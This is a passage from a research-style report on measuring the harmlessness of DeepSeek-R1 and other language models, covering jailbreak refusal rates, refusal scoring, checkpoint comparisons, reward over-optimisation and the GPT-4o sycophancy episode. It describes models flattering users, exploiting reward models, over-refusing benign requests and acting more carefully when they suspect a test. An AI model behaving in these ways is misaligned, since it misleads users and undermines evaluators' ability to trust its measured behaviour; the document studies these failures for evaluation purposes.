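Filters could account for some of the gap between DeepSeek's 94% and the American models' 8%. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran downloaded weights rather than DeepSeek's service. Two of the American models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, are available only through services, which may have their own filters. Filters are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because in DeepSeek's own tests its unfiltered V3 gave unsafe answers to only 36.4% of adversarial prompts.

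Results for one DeepSeek model don't carry over to the next. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) tested two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2. On ordinary harmful prompts, the standard version had a violation rate of 0.33% and the Speciale version 11.67%. On adversarial prompts, the rates were 9.60% and 45.33%. Hasan and Biswas had found that refusal and compliance were fairly stable within a model family, and suggested that one model could represent its family reasonably well. The two versions of V3.2 are a clear exception, so an evaluator should test the exact release that people will use.

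*K2-Horizon* (2026) reports a test of frontier models from 2026 acting as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 fully refused 69.6% of 194 directly malicious requests, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash fully refused 58.8%. Some of the other answers were too vague to use, but Kimi K3 gave usable help with about a quarter of the requests and DeepSeek-V4-Flash with about a third. The developers of a competing model ran the test, which would normally be a reason for suspicion, but their own model had the lowest refusal rate of the four they compared.

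The same test included 57 harmless tasks. Three of the models refused none, and the fourth, GLM-5.2, refused one. By the 3/*n* rule, a model with no refusals could refuse up to about 5% of such tasks, so these results can't show that GLM-5.2 over-refuses more than the others.

Government testing of harmlessness has lagged. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, covers only capability and cost. It reports that the model did better on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen than on CAISI's own, some of which are not public. Developers' choice of safety benchmarks deserves the same scrutiny.

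Current models also sometimes notice that they are being tested. *SayDo* (2026) covers hazardous tasks from chat to robot control. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's reasoning showed suspicion of a test in 39% of 660 hazardous episodes, compared with 14% for all the models together, and in 31% of the harmless episodes. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, its score will overstate how harmless it is in ordinary use. These percentages don't prove that this happened, but they are a good reason to include prompts that look like real users' messages.

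### Whose definition of harm

An evaluator has to decide how much credit to give a refusal, and DeepSeek did this in three different ways. On HarmBench, it counted the filter's refusals as safe. On its in-house test, it reported them separately. On its multilingual test, it gave 5 points for a safe answer, 4 for a refusal and 0 for an unsafe answer. Giving refusals different amounts of credit in the in-house results produces the following scores out of 100.

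| Credit for a refusal | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 with filter | A model that refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2 | 64.2 | 0 |
| Four fifths | 73.7 | 86.0 | 80 |
| Full | 74.8 | 91.5 | 100 |

The filter improves the score only if a refusal earns at least 23% of the credit given to a safe answer. On DeepSeek's multilingual test, the unfiltered DeepSeek-R1 averaged 74.2 and GPT-4o averaged 75.2. A program that refused every question would have scored 80, higher than either model.

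Countries also disagree about what is harmful. DeepSeek's in-house test lists surrogacy and euthanasia as illegal medical practices, but each is legal in some countries, so a clear explanation of how to arrange one could be unsafe in one country and helpful in another. Refusing to explain how to get around network restrictions is correct by the standard for DeepSeek's filter, but an evaluator in a country without such restrictions would probably call it over-refusal. HarmBench also has a national slant because it started from the policies of four American companies.

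Outsiders can't check DeepSeek-R1 against the definition of harm used in its training, because the labelling guidelines are unpublished. They can instead publish their own definition with the test and break down the results by category, so that readers who don't regard song lyrics as a safety problem can leave them out.

Political questions produce the sharpest disagreement. CAISI faulted answers that repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party, and found that DeepSeek's models gave such answers four times as often as the American ones. Ticong reports that DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* describes a later test with more questions, in which R1-0528 agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese. CAISI called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had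 tested. The measure covers only one government's positions, so it can't show whether any of these models repeat other governments' misleading claims.

China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) describes many of R1-0528's answers to political questions as templates full of official slogans, and notes that earlier versions of DeepSeek-R1 more often tried to give a substantive answer. The usual harmlessness benchmarks would miss this change. HarmBench would count a slogan as a safe answer, and XSTest would probably count it as compliance, since it accepts any direct attempt to answer. If the labels behind the safety reward followed the filter's rule about local policies, the same slogan could meet DeepSeek's definition of harmlessness and fail CAISI's. An evaluator would need to ask political questions in both Chinese and English to detect the change, and to grade what the answers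 say separately from whether the model refused.

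## Separate the final stage from the training before it

DeepSeek-R1 could explain which cleaning products not to mix, or refuse to help someone poison a neighbour, without having learned either response from the reward models. To credit these responses to the final preference-tuning stage, an evaluator has to compare the released model with one trained without that stage, but in most of the available comparisons the models also differ in several other ways.

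### Other causes of good behaviour

Pretraining may be responsible for a model's harmlessness. A developer can remove dangerous text from the training data, and a model trained on little text about nerve agents gives poor help with them whatever the later rewards were. Pretraining can also teach a model how chatbots talk. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some of the web pages used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for DeepSeek-R1, contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it didn't include them deliberately. If some of those answers were refusals, the base model was trained on examples of refusing before the final stage.

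Supervised fine-tuning is a more likely cause, since it directly shows the model what to say. Just before the final stage, DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples. About 178,000 covered general tasks, and some were reused from DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data. DeepSeek doesn't report how many were refusals or careful answers to risky questions.

System prompts (standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation) and external filters can also make a model look safer without any training. Users of a closed service usually can't switch these off, so they can't be sure that a refusal comes from the model.

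Whether a model reasons before answering can also affect its safety. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested four sizes of Qwen3, which can run with reasoning on or off. With the same weights, turning reasoning on raised the share of unsafe final answers at every size, by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points, although the smallest increase could be chance. An evaluator who compares two checkpoints in different modes may mistake this effect for an effect of training.

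### Which models to compare

The cleanest test is to run the final stage again from the same checkpoint, with the same prompts and number of steps, but without the preference rewards. Latif and colleagues ran a similarly controlled comparison when they tried to make VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, safer. They used evolution strategies, a method that makes slightly altered copies of a model, scores each copy's answers, and moves the weights towards the copies that score better.

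Two of their runs used the same 30 prompts and the same reward, and differed only in a penalty for moving away from the starting weights. The rate of unsafe responses was 3.8 points lower with the penalty (95% interval 1.6 to 6.1). The penalty probably caused the difference, though with only one run of each, it could be due to chance. A third run used group relative policy optimisation, DeepSeek's algorithm, and barely improved on the original model. But it used 1,000 prompts and a different number of sampled answers, so the researchers don't attribute its poor result to the algorithm.

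Outsiders usually have to make do with four other comparisons, listed here from strongest to weakest.

| Comparison | What else may differ | Models for DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints just before and after the stage | All the other rewards and prompts in the stage | Dev3 (not public) and DeepSeek-R1 |
| A sibling trained without the stage | Base model, size and sometimes data | The six distilled models |
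| The base model and the released model | All the training after pretraining | DeepSeek-V3-Base and DeepSeek-R1 |
| Successive public versions | Anything the developer changed | DeepSeek-R1 and R1-0528 |

Checkpoints from before and after the final stage share the same pretraining and supervised examples, so that earlier training can't explain a difference between them, but other rewards used in the final stage can. The size of the difference also depends on the starting point. If supervised fine-tuning has already taught a model to refuse nearly every dangerous request, even an excellent safety reward will produce little improvement.

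Comparing the base model with the released one measures the combined effect of supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. Base models are also hard to test because they continue text instead of answering, and a judge may count a rambling continuation as safe. Latif and colleagues had a related problem with VibeThinker-3B, which gave a final answer to only 63.8% of the prompts in AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Of those answers, 18.3% were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would have lowered the reported unsafe rate to 11.7%.

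Successive versions of a model are the weakest evidence because a developer can change everything between them. R1-0528 gives more templated answers to political questions than the original DeepSeek-R1 did. New safety labels or new supervised examples could have caused this.

### What open pipelines show

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) notes that developers don't regularly release intermediate checkpoints. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. For *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), it released the model from the end of every stage, together with the training data. After pretraining, the main Olmo 3 models go through supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation, and reinforcement learning that relies largely on answers a program can check, so preference tuning is the second-to-last stage. The models have two branches: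 Instruct, which answers directly, and Think, which reasons first.

Latif and colleagues tested 12 checkpoints of the smaller Olmo 3 model on harmful requests from AILuminate and another benchmark, SORRY-Bench. These are the percentages of final answers that a judge model labelled unsafe.

| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
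| Instruct, after all stages | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after all stages | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning produced nearly all of the safety gains. Direct preference optimisation then made both branches less safe, and the last stage recovered some of the lost safety on SORRY-Bench.

The unsafe rate on AILuminate fell by 25.6 points between the base model and the finished Instruct model, even though the two stages after supervised fine-tuning raised it by 5.0 points. Someone who compared only the base and finished models might well credit preference tuning for the drop. AILuminate has 1,200 prompts, so the standard error of the 5.0-point rise is about 1.1 points, and chance in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain it. The 0.9-point rise on SORRY-Bench could be due to chance.

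There are several reasons not to apply this result directly to DeepSeek-R1. Latif and colleagues didn't test over-refusal at each stage. Supervised fine-tuning may have made the Instruct model refuse too much, in which case some of the later rise in unsafe answers came with a drop in needless refusals. The researchers also drew only one answer per prompt and relied mainly on a single judge model.

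Olmo 3's preference data also had a different purpose from DeepSeek's safety labels. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of the preference pairs came from a simple rule that an answer by a large Qwen3 model is better than one by a very small one. GPT judged another 125,000 pairs, and 10,000 more covered longer conversations. A stage that explicitly rewards safe answers could easily have the opposite effect on safety from Olmo 3's preference stage.

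Olmo 3's preference stage did strongly increase sycophantic agreement, the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong. The same paper reports that the rate more than doubled after direct preference optimisation and stayed high through the last stage. The researchers also trained two models from the same supervised checkpoint, one on each of the two large sets of pairs. The pairs chosen by model size produced more sycophancy than the GPT-judged pairs. As the paper's title indicates, neutral preference data can have this effect, so a developer can increase a trait without meaning to reward it.

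Ettinger and colleagues separated the effect of the method from that of the data. Direct preference optimisation improved their model, but further supervised fine-tuning on the same preferred answers made it worse. The gain therefore depended on the contrast between good and bad answers, not just on more examples of good ones.

Tülu 3, an earlier open pipeline, has the same three stages. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that Tülu 3's preference stage substantially raised scores on chat benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena. The last stage, a short run of reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts, was meant to improve skills such as mathematics. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that the average score on six safety tests fell after that run, from 87.2 to 85.5 for the smaller model and from 89.0 to 88.3 for the larger one.

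Those losses are small, but a reader who saw only the final scores would not expect them. The smaller Tülu 3 model scored about 10 points higher on safety than Llama 3.1 Instruct, Meta's own chat model from the same base. That comparison shows which recipe produced a safer model on these tests, but not that Tülu 3's last stage slightly reduced safety. The developers had chosen the final checkpoint for its results in mathematics and instruction following.

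On this evidence, supervised data matters more for harmlessness and preference tuning matters more for chat scores. The effects of supervised data can also persist through later training. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) followed quirks that Tülu 3 had learned from its supervised examples through the two later stages. The quirks generally didn't disappear, though some grew stronger and others weaker in ways the researchers couldn't predict. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about safety training followed by helpfulness training. A behaviour seen in the final model may therefore come from an earlier stage.

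### What DeepSeek's own scores show

Without the Dev checkpoints, outsiders have to rely on the scores that DeepSeek published for each stage, none of which measures safety.

These scores allow a better estimate for helpfulness than the jump from Dev3 to the released model alone. Between Dev1 and Dev2, DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning with reasoning and language rewards but no preference rewards. The model's AlpacaEval score rose by 5.7 points and its Arena-Hard score fell by 3.8. In the final stage, its AlpacaEval score rose by 25.5 points and its Arena-Hard score by 16.7.

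The first 1,300 steps of the final stage, like the earlier round, had no preference rewards. If those steps affected the scores about as much as the earlier round did, most of the gain came in the last 400. This isn't certain, because DeepSeek doesn't report the length of the earlier round and Dev3 had received much more supervised training than Dev1. The comparison is still fairly good evidence that the preference rewards raised the preference scores.

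Other gains in the final stage probably have other causes. The model's rating on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, rose from 1746 to 2029, and its score on Aider-Polyglot, a code-editing test, rose from 44.8 to 53.3. The coding rewards probably explain both gains. The model's score on IF-Eval, the test of instructions about format, rose from 72.0 at Dev2 to 78.1 at Dev3 and 83.3 on release. DeepSeek links the model's performance on IF-Eval to instruction-following data in both the supervised and reinforcement learning stages.

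The equivalent estimate isn't possible for harmlessness, and reasoning rewards could have raised or lowered the unsafe rate. Ettinger and colleagues also trained versions of Olmo 3 by reinforcement learning straight from the base model, and Latif and colleagues tested them. On SORRY-Bench, the base model's unsafe rate was 39.0%. The rate was 10.3% for the version trained to follow precise instructions, 25.7% for the coding version, 35.1% for the mathematics version and 55.7% for the version trained on general tasks. Training on code or instruction following can therefore lower the unsafe rate without any reward for safety, though the lower rate may partly reflect less competent answers.

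DeepSeek-V3 is a rough comparison because it shares a base model with DeepSeek-R1. Without the filter, DeepSeek-V3's unsafe rate on DeepSeek's in-house questions was 7.6 points lower than DeepSeek-R1's. DeepSeek-R1's training after the base model, taken as a whole, therefore left it less safe than DeepSeek-V3. The safety reward may still have helped, since Dev3 could have been less safe than the released model. The gap is also within the range that Latif and colleagues found from turning on reasoning in Qwen3, so reasoning at length may explain some of it.

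DeepSeek could answer much of this question with little work by running its 1,120 in-house questions on Dev3 and, if it kept one, on a checkpoint from step 1,300 of the final stage. Comparing that checkpoint with the finished model would exclude the steps that used only reasoning rewards. It wouldn't separate the effects of the safety and helpfulness rewards, and the helpfulness reward might make the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Two large opposing effects could produce a small overall change, and only another training run without the safety reward would reveal them.

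### The distilled models as a substitute

The six distilled models are the nearest public equivalent to Dev3. DeepSeek made Dev3 by fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3-Base on the 800,000 supervised examples. It made the distilled models by fine-tuning smaller Qwen and Llama models on the same examples, for the same two or three passes, with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

*DeepSeek-R1* gives two different sources for these examples. In the section on distillation, it attributes them to the model DeepSeek-R1, but in the more detailed section on data, it says that the reasoning examples came from the checkpoint after the first round of reinforcement learning. If the detailed account is right, the distilled models learned nothing from the final stage, even indirectly.

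The comparison is imperfect because the distilled models and Dev3 had different starting points. The 7B model that Hasan and Biswas tested began as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is specialised in mathematics. Dev3 had a much larger and more general base, so its unsafe rate could have been very different. The largest distilled model began as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained as a chat model, so some of its refusals may come from that earlier training. The 14B and 32B Qwen models and the 8B Llama model are better choices because they started from general base models.

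An evaluator can test these models alongside DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a related model trained without supervised fine-tuning or preference rewards. For example, the evaluator could give them all the same request for help with a poison.

- If DeepSeek-R1-Zero refuses, the model could have learned to refuse without the supervised examples or the preference rewards.
- If DeepSeek-R1-Zero helps but the distilled models all refuse, the supervised examples were probably enough.
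- If only DeepSeek-R1 refuses, the final stage becomes the leading explanation.

One refusal is weak evidence, so the evaluator should repeat the test with several hundred requests of the same type. Even if DeepSeek-R1 consistently refuses and the smaller models don't, the supervised examples might have taught only the very large model to refuse. Comparing the 14B and 32B Qwen models would show whether refusals become more common with size, but the trend might not hold for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, about 20 times as many as the 32B model.

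### Telling a real change from noise

Neighbouring checkpoints often differ by only a few points, and careless testing can produce differences that large. Latif and colleagues twice compared VibeThinker-3B with the version they had trained by group relative policy optimisation. Both comparisons used the same recorded settings, and the models always chose their most probable next token, so the results should have been nearly identical. The trained version was 3.0 points less safe in one comparison and 5.5 points safer in the other. When they then drew eight answers per prompt, the difference was 0.2 points, with a 95% interval from 1.9 points safer to 1.6 points less safe.

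Giving both checkpoints the same questions makes the comparison more precise, because only the questions on which they differ count. Suppose DeepSeek ran its 1,120 questions on Dev3 and the released model. On 70 questions only Dev3 gave an unsafe answer, and on 30 only the released model did. The net improvement is 40 questions, or 3.6 points. If *b* and *c* are the two counts and *n* is the number of questions, the standard error is

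$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{1}{1120}\sqrt{100 - \frac{40^2}{1120}} \approx 0.009$$

or 0.9 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 1.8 to 5.3 points. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated would roughly double the standard error, and the same improvement could then pass for chance.

This interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. A second training run from the same starting checkpoint could end with a different unsafe rate, and a judge model could share the biases of the reward. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, the researchers addressed both problems by training each type of model with three random seeds, using scores from one of two judge models, and grading the results with the other. Latif and colleagues trained and graded VibeThinker-3B with the same judge, and they acknowledge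 that their improvement still needs independent confirmation.

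## Look for signs that the model exploited its reward

Comparing checkpoints can show that the final stage changed a model, but some of the changes may be habits that raise the reward model's score without improving the answers. In the usual pattern, called over-optimisation, the score keeps rising throughout training while the real quality of the answers rises and then falls. An outsider with only the finished model can't track the score and quality over training, so they have to look for the resulting habits, such as padding, flattery or needless caution.

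### How score and quality come apart

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example with three possible answers that adapts easily to the cleaning-products question. Suppose the untuned model gives a full explanation 49% of the time, advises the user to read the labels 49% of the time, and mostly praises the user for asking a responsible question 2% of the time. The true quality of these answers is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's score gives 60% weight to true quality and 40% to praise for the user. If praise is rated 1 for the third answer and 0 for the others, the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

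This reward model would do well on most tests, because it ranks the full explanation above the advice about labels and the third answer rarely appears. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives the following results for a moderate and a very small coefficient β.

| | Full explanation | Read the labels | Praise | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
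| β = 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| β = 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Moderate optimisation improves the model, but stronger optimisation makes it worse than it was at the start, even though its reward score is higher than at either earlier stage.

### The scaling law and later tests of it

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how quality changes as optimisation continues. Paying people to judge quality at every point would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model judged it instead. The researchers had the gold model label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90% of them. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded the gold model's score.

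They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gain in gold score was approximately

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

α and β are constants fitted to the results, and β is not the KL coefficient. A larger α makes quality rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it turn down sooner. For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, that is a KL divergence of about 7.4, and the gain has fallen to zero by about 55.

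Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. Adding a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence and had much the same effect as stopping early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall in quality. If the proxy's score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with a third of the variance, three quarters of any gain in score would be real, and quality would keep rising with the score. Quality falls only if the errors grow as the answers become less like the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher even after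 the extra length stops being useful. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues had seen policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) extended the law to newer models and to the amount of preference data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons. By that law, doubling DeepSeek's 66,000 preference pairs would raise the achievable gain by only about 3%. It is clearer that growth is slow than that it follows this exact formula. For the smallest proxy, the square-root formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation, plain log *M* for 99.0%, and growth in proportion to *M* for only 57.1%.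 Aouad and colleagues used best-of-*n* sampling and an idealised version of reinforcement learning, and have not yet tested the law on human preferences or a policy trained in the usual way.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation, with GPT-4's judgements used as a proxy for true quality. Correcting the training objective for length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

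Rubrics have the same weakness. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical rubrics improved its score on a separate test until about step 240, when it reached 31.2%. That score then declined while the training score climbed to 72%. Developers can slow the process by retraining the reward model on new feedback, but according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), each round helps less than the one before.

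An imperfect reward model doesn't always produce a rise and then a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists other possible curves, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. A proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks them correctly. An outsider therefore can't infer over-optimisation just from knowing that a developer used a flawed reward model for many steps.

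### DeepSeek-R1's reward curve

A graph of reward hacking in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* shows the helpfulness reward rising during training while performance on Codeforces falls. DeepSeek explains that a reward model with systematic errors can teach a policy to write answers that score well but that people wouldn't prefer, and that this can hurt performance on complex reasoning tasks. DeepSeek therefore used the preference rewards only in the last 400 steps.

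The graph is good evidence that something went wrong, but it isn't directly comparable to the curves in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Their gold score measured the same thing as the proxy, whereas Codeforces measures programming and the reward model was meant to measure helpfulness on general questions. Programming performance could have declined even if the general answers were improving, for instance because training had shortened the model's reasoning. A graph of human judgements of helpfulness at each checkpoint would show whether the general answers got worse too, but DeepSeek didn't publish one.

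Nobody could have found this problem from the released model. Its Codeforces rating is well above Dev3's, probably because the final stage also rewarded correct code and DeepSeek limited its use of the preference rewards.

The limit makes severe over-optimisation less likely but doesn't rule it out. In *Rubric Dropout*, quality peaked well before step 400, though with different models and rewards. The right number of steps depends on the reward model's errors and on how far each step moves the policy. DeepSeek says that a reward given by a model becomes easier to exploit as training continues, and lists this as an unsolved problem with its method.

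### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A fault of this kind can reach the public, as it did with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI rolled out an update on 24 and 25 April 2025. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that users soon complained the model had become obsequious. They noticed even though OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and hadn't actively announced it.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI described the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison had called that post "relatively thin", but he welcomed the longer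 account that followed (Willison, 2025).

That account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes an update that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

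Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy and had no release test that measured it. The company launched the update because of the positive results from users.

Those results were weaker evidence than they seemed, because OpenAI's user trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the new reward used. If flattery earns more thumbs-up ratings, a model trained to earn them will also do well in the trial. DeepSeek created a similar overlap by using the Arena-Hard prompt in both training and testing.

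Users could tell that GPT-4o was flattering them, but not why. A new reward, a new system prompt, the changes to memory or new supervised examples could each have caused it. The public learned the likely cause only when OpenAI disclosed it, and OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs-up reward, so outsiders still can't tell how much of the flattery that reward caused.

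In a less harmful example, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, starting with GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit partly to rewards used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality. Anyone could measure how often the models used these words, but only OpenAI could connect the habit to those rewards.

### Paired prompts for milder habits

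GPT-4o's flattery was strong enough for users to notice in ordinary conversation, but detecting milder habits requires an experiment. The evaluator writes two versions of a prompt that differ only in a suspected cue, samples answers to both, and counts how often the habit appears in each. The difference in frequency is the effect of the cue. These pairs cover five common symptoms.

| Habit | First version | Second version | What to count |
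|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive length | A question with a one-line answer | The same question after three sentences of irrelevant background | Extra words and extra correct facts |
| Excessive formatting | A question about why bleach and ammonia are dangerous together | The same question, with a note that a program will read the answer aloud | Answers with headings, bold type or bullet points |
| Flattery | A stranger's poem to assess | The same poem, presented as the user's own | The rating the model gives |
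| Empty hedging | A question about the boiling point of water at sea level | The same question, "for a health class" | Caveats that don't change the answer |
| Blanket refusal | How to stop a Python process | How to kill a Python process | Refusals |

In four of the five pairs, the second version should make little or no difference. Formatting is the exception, because bullet points are useless in speech. A model that uses them in 70% of ordinary answers and 65% of answers meant to be read aloud barely adapts its formatting to the user's situation. The last pair is designed like the prompts in XSTest, which already cover refusals thoroughly.

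The evaluator also needs a baseline. Nearly every chat model flatters a little, so a small effect may not be unusual. Also, a habit that appears equally often in both versions cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one from the other. If a model answers every simple question in 400 words, with or without the irrelevant background, the evaluator can detect the problem only by comparing its answers with those of another model or of people. For DeepSeek-R1, the distilled models trained from general base models can again stand in for the unreleased Dev3.

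Some caveats are useful, so an evaluator also needs to check whether the model hedges when it is unsure. If it does, its hedged answers should contain more errors than its unhedged ones. If both kinds are wrong equally often, say 10% of the time, the caveats give the reader no information. Apologies can be just as uninformative. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. An evaluator can test for this by counting apologies in conversations where nothing has gone wrong.

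Testing more habits makes a false positive more likely. With five independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 23%, so the evaluator should use a threshold of about 1% for each test. Planned tests also find only the habits that someone thought to include, and nobody would have thought to include goblins. It is therefore worth reading a few hundred ordinary answers before choosing the pairs.

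### A flattery test with numbers

*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adapts a test of flattery from research on human politeness. In one scenario, someone bakes a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The prompt gives the expert's real opinion as a rating from one to five stars, and the model chooses what the expert would say from eight remarks, such as "terrible" or "not amazing". Because the prompt includes the real opinion, the evaluator can tell when a remark is kinder than that opinion.

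The researchers then fitted a formula that describes how a speaker balances informing the listener against pleasing them. Its simplest form is

$$P(u \mid s, \varphi) \propto \exp\Big(\alpha\big[\varphi \log P(s \mid u) + (1-\varphi)\, \mathbb{E}(V \mid u)\big]\Big)$$

The remark is *u* and the true rating is *s*. $P(s \mid u)$ is the probability that a literal-minded listener infers the true rating from the remark, and $\mathbb{E}(V \mid u)$ is the average rating the listener would infer. The number α measures how consistently the speaker picks the best remark. A speaker with φ = 1 cares only about being informative, and one with φ = 0 cares only about being kind. The full model adds a speaker who also considers how this balance looks to the listener, and φ is the balance the speaker wants to project.

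Suppose the cake deserves one star, and the listener takes "bad" to mean one or two stars and "not amazing" to mean anything from one to four. If α = 1 and the speaker can make only these two remarks, a speaker with φ = 0.50 says "not amazing" 54% of the time, and one with φ = 0.30 says it 62% of the time.

Results from people are a rough guide to what size of change is meaningful. In the original experiment, the estimate of φ was 0.49 for people asked to be informative and 0.37 for people asked to be kind, a difference of 0.12. The guide is only rough because people rated opinions on a slightly different scale. Murthy and colleagues found that the same instructions moved language models in the same direction as people, but further.

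An evaluator could give DeepSeek-R1 two versions of the cake scenario, one in which a stranger baked the cake and one in which the user did. The following results are invented, except for the last row.

| | First φ | Second φ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, stranger's cake and user's cake | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| Distilled 32B model, same two versions | 0.50 | 0.42 | −0.08 |
| People, asked to be informative and asked to be kind | 0.49 | 0.37 | −0.12 |

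In this example, DeepSeek-R1's φ falls by 0.12 more than the baseline model's just because the cake is the user's. That extra fall is as large as the effect of explicitly asking people to be kind, so it would be a substantial amount of flattery.

In the simplified two-remark version, DeepSeek-R1's use of "not amazing" rises by about 8 percentage points and the baseline's by about 3, an excess of about 5 points. The evaluator would need many answers to establish that excess, because its 95% margin of error doesn't fall to 5 points until each model has given about 1,600 independent answers to each version. The evaluator should also vary the scenarios to include poems, presentations and other work, because asking about the same cake 1,600 times wouldn't be enough.

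The distilled model is a better baseline than DeepSeek-V3 here because it also reasons before answering. Murthy and colleagues found that reasoning versions of commercial models put more weight on being informative and less on being kind. In a comparison with a model that answers directly, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning could therefore hide some of the flattery it learned from its reward. Choosing among fixed remarks is also much simpler than holding a real conversation, so the evaluator should confirm any large effect by asking both models to review real work in their own words.

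### Habits with other causes

Long or flattering answers don't prove that the reward model was at fault, because people often like them. If labellers prefer flattery, an accurate reward model will reward it, and the fault lies in the labels or in the decision to treat them as a measure of helpfulness. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't cover this case, since their gold model is correct by definition. GPT-4o may well be such a case. The thumbs-up ratings probably reflected what users liked at that moment, so a reward model that predicted the ratings more accurately would not have solved the problem.

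For DeepSeek-R1, outsiders can check the labels separately because DeepSeek-V3 produced them using published instructions. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a suitable way to test preferences between answers. A language model rewrites an answer to add one feature, such as jargon or vagueness, and then rewrites the result to remove it. For vagueness, the second rewrite has to be about as long as the first, so that length doesn't influence the choice between them.

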